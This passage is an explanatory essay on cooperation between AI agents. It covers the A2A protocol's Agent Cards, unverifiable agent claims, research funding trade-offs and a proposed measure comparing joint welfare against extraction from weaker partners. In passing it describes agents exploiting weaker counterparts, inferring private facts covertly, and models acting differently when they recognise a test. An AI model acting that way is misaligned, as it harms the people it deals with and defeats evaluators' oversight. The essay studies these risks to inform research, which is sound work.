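### What an agent's card leaves out

A protocol can make agents more open without making any model better at inference. One example is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address that states who the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and follows the task through states such as "working", "completed" and "rejected". In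 one state, "input required", the agent pauses until the other side supplies something it needs.

A2A therefore has standard ways to describe abilities and ask questions, but none to state plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a principle called opaque execution, under which agents work together without having to share their thoughts, plans or tools. Companies have good reasons to want this. A supplier's agent that published its whole plan might reveal the lowest price it would accept. But an agent that wants to commit to something, such as delivering a translation by noon, can do so only in ordinary text, with no standard record that others could later compare with what it did.

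The card's claims may also be false. An agent's provider can sign the card, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that the signature shows only where the card came from and that nobody has altered it. Signing makes it easier to hold the provider accountable for a claim, but the claim is still closer to cheap talk than to verifiable disclosure. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists checking cards at scale as an unsolved problem.

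*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared A2A and four other protocols with what groups of agents would need to make decisions together. None of the five had a built-in way to vote, record dissent or refer a decision to a human. A2A also lacked a structured way to challenge a claim and get a reply. Developers could add such features as extensions, but by June 2026 nobody had proposed one. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in 2025, had separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and making a counter-offer. An extension that restored these message types and added a deadline would give reputation systems something to check. It would also give rivals more published material to draw inferences from, but it wouldn't improve their ability to infer.

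### Would the skills arrive anyway?

Some research on cooperation will improve inference whatever its aims, and people disagree about how much this matters. One side thinks it matters little because inference skills come with general training. GPT-4, for example, could already guess where Reddit users lived. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents that understand customers and competitors. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that for some properties of agents these incentives are strong and the prospects for regulation limited, so it may be more useful to ask how to reduce the risks as such agents spread. On this view, a small research field would have little effect on when inference skills arrive. It would mainly help people understand these skills and get the open alternatives ready sooner.

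The other side replies that a benchmark gives developers a target and a published method saves them from having to invent it. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns in its course that capabilities for influencing others would make a misaligned system much more dangerous, and that a decision to publish is often irreversible. It advises researchers to err on the side of caution and consult colleagues who care about safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) supports making agents better at cooperation only if the work limits "capabilities externalities", side effects that speed up AI progress in general.

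Both sides can be right about the direction of the effect and still disagree about its size. In an invented example, easy covert inference would arrive in 12 months without the programme and good protection against it in 36, leaving people exposed for 24 months. If the programme brings inference forward by two months and protection by 12, they are exposed for only 14. If it brings inference forward by the same two months but protection by only one, they are exposed for 25, so the programme has done harm.

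The argument that inference skills will arrive anyway also weakens the case for funding them, because general training would then produce any benefits they have for cooperation without the programme. The case for funding parts of the open route is weaker for the same reason. The newest models on *HumanAgencyBench* already asked far more questions than older ones, and companies built A2A for their own reasons. Outside money would probably make the most difference in building standard ways of declaring plans, checking claims and recording promises. Companies have had less reason to build these because much of the benefit would go to everyone who deals with the agents.

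### When gains in coercion cancel

Dafoe and colleagues give a reason to be less worried even if both routes advance together. They propose, as a baseline hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and they think these benefits will often outweigh any harm to outsiders. Gains in coercive skill partly cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither becomes much more likely to beat the other. Dafoe and colleagues add that in biological and cultural evolution, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

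They say that the cancelling argument works best when coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another. Where coercion destroys things, they rely on deterrence, as with nuclear weapons. The main weakness of the hypothesis is that they leave open how far it depends on who gains the competence. If only one chess player trains, the other has no gain to cancel the first player's advantage. A bank's agent may run on the newest model while its customer has an old one or none at all, and improvements to Zhan and colleagues' chatbots did not make the people who talked to them harder to question. Even when the gains do cancel, both sides have spent resources on training that leaves them roughly where they started.

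Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of skill completely. Groups have often learned to cooperate by competing with other groups, so training that imitates this process would teach coercion too. And cooperation often depends on punishment, so agents that could never threaten a penalty might be safe to deal with but unable to enforce an agreement.

### Measuring cooperation against extraction

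A funder could learn more from a fairly simple measurement than from these general arguments. For any intervention, such as a training method or a new protocol, researchers would compare two changes. The first is the change in joint welfare, Δ*W*, when agents that have the intervention work together on cooperative tasks. Joint welfare should include outsiders whom the agents affect, since otherwise price-fixing by two sellers would count as a success. The second is the change in extraction, Δ*E*, when an agent with the intervention meets a weaker partner without it. Extraction is how much worse off the partner ends up than if it had refused to deal. Researchers should tell the stronger agent to maximise its own payoff, because they need to know what it can do as well as what it tends to do.

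The following example is invented. All figures are average points per encounter.

| | Joint welfare in cooperative tasks | Weaker partner's loss | Partner's loss if it has the intervention too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 5 | – |
| Training to ask and declare | 72 | 7 | 5 |
| Training to infer silently | 70 | 15 | 6 |

Judged by cooperation alone, the two kinds of training look much alike, with gains of 12 and 10 points. But training to ask and declare raises extraction by 2 points, and training to infer silently raises it by 10. Suppose a share *s* of all encounters are attempts to exploit a weaker partner, and the funder gives no credit for what the exploiter wins. The average benefit of an intervention is then

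(1 − *s*) · Δ*W* − *s* · Δ*E*

Training to ask and declare does more good than harm as long as *s* is below 12/14, or about 86%. The limit for training to infer is 50%. If the funder counts the weaker partner's losses double, the limits fall to 75% and 33%.

The last column tests Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis. In this example, most of the extra extraction disappears once the partner has the same training, so a funder might support inference research on condition that weaker parties get the results too. Real figures could be quite different. Training agents to declare their intentions might also make them more persuasive, which could increase extraction more than training them to infer does.

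The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that such tests have problems, since models may have seen the classic games in their training data, small changes in wording can change their behaviour, and they may act differently when they recognise a test. Some current agents may also seem harmless only because they are bad at pursuing goals. Researchers would therefore have to vary the tasks and repeat the measurement as models improve. The Foundation prefers to test properties of agents one at a time, and to use whole scenarios to check predictions based on the results.

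The measurement would also miss harm that occurs outside any encounter, as when an agent works out who wrote an anonymous post. To address this, researchers could adapt M R and colleagues' condition without questions. They could test the agent before and after the intervention by giving it a volunteer's public traces, forbidding it to ask anything, and counting its correct inferences about the volunteer. If that count rises, the intervention has advanced covert inference too, even if its designers only meant to improve conversation.
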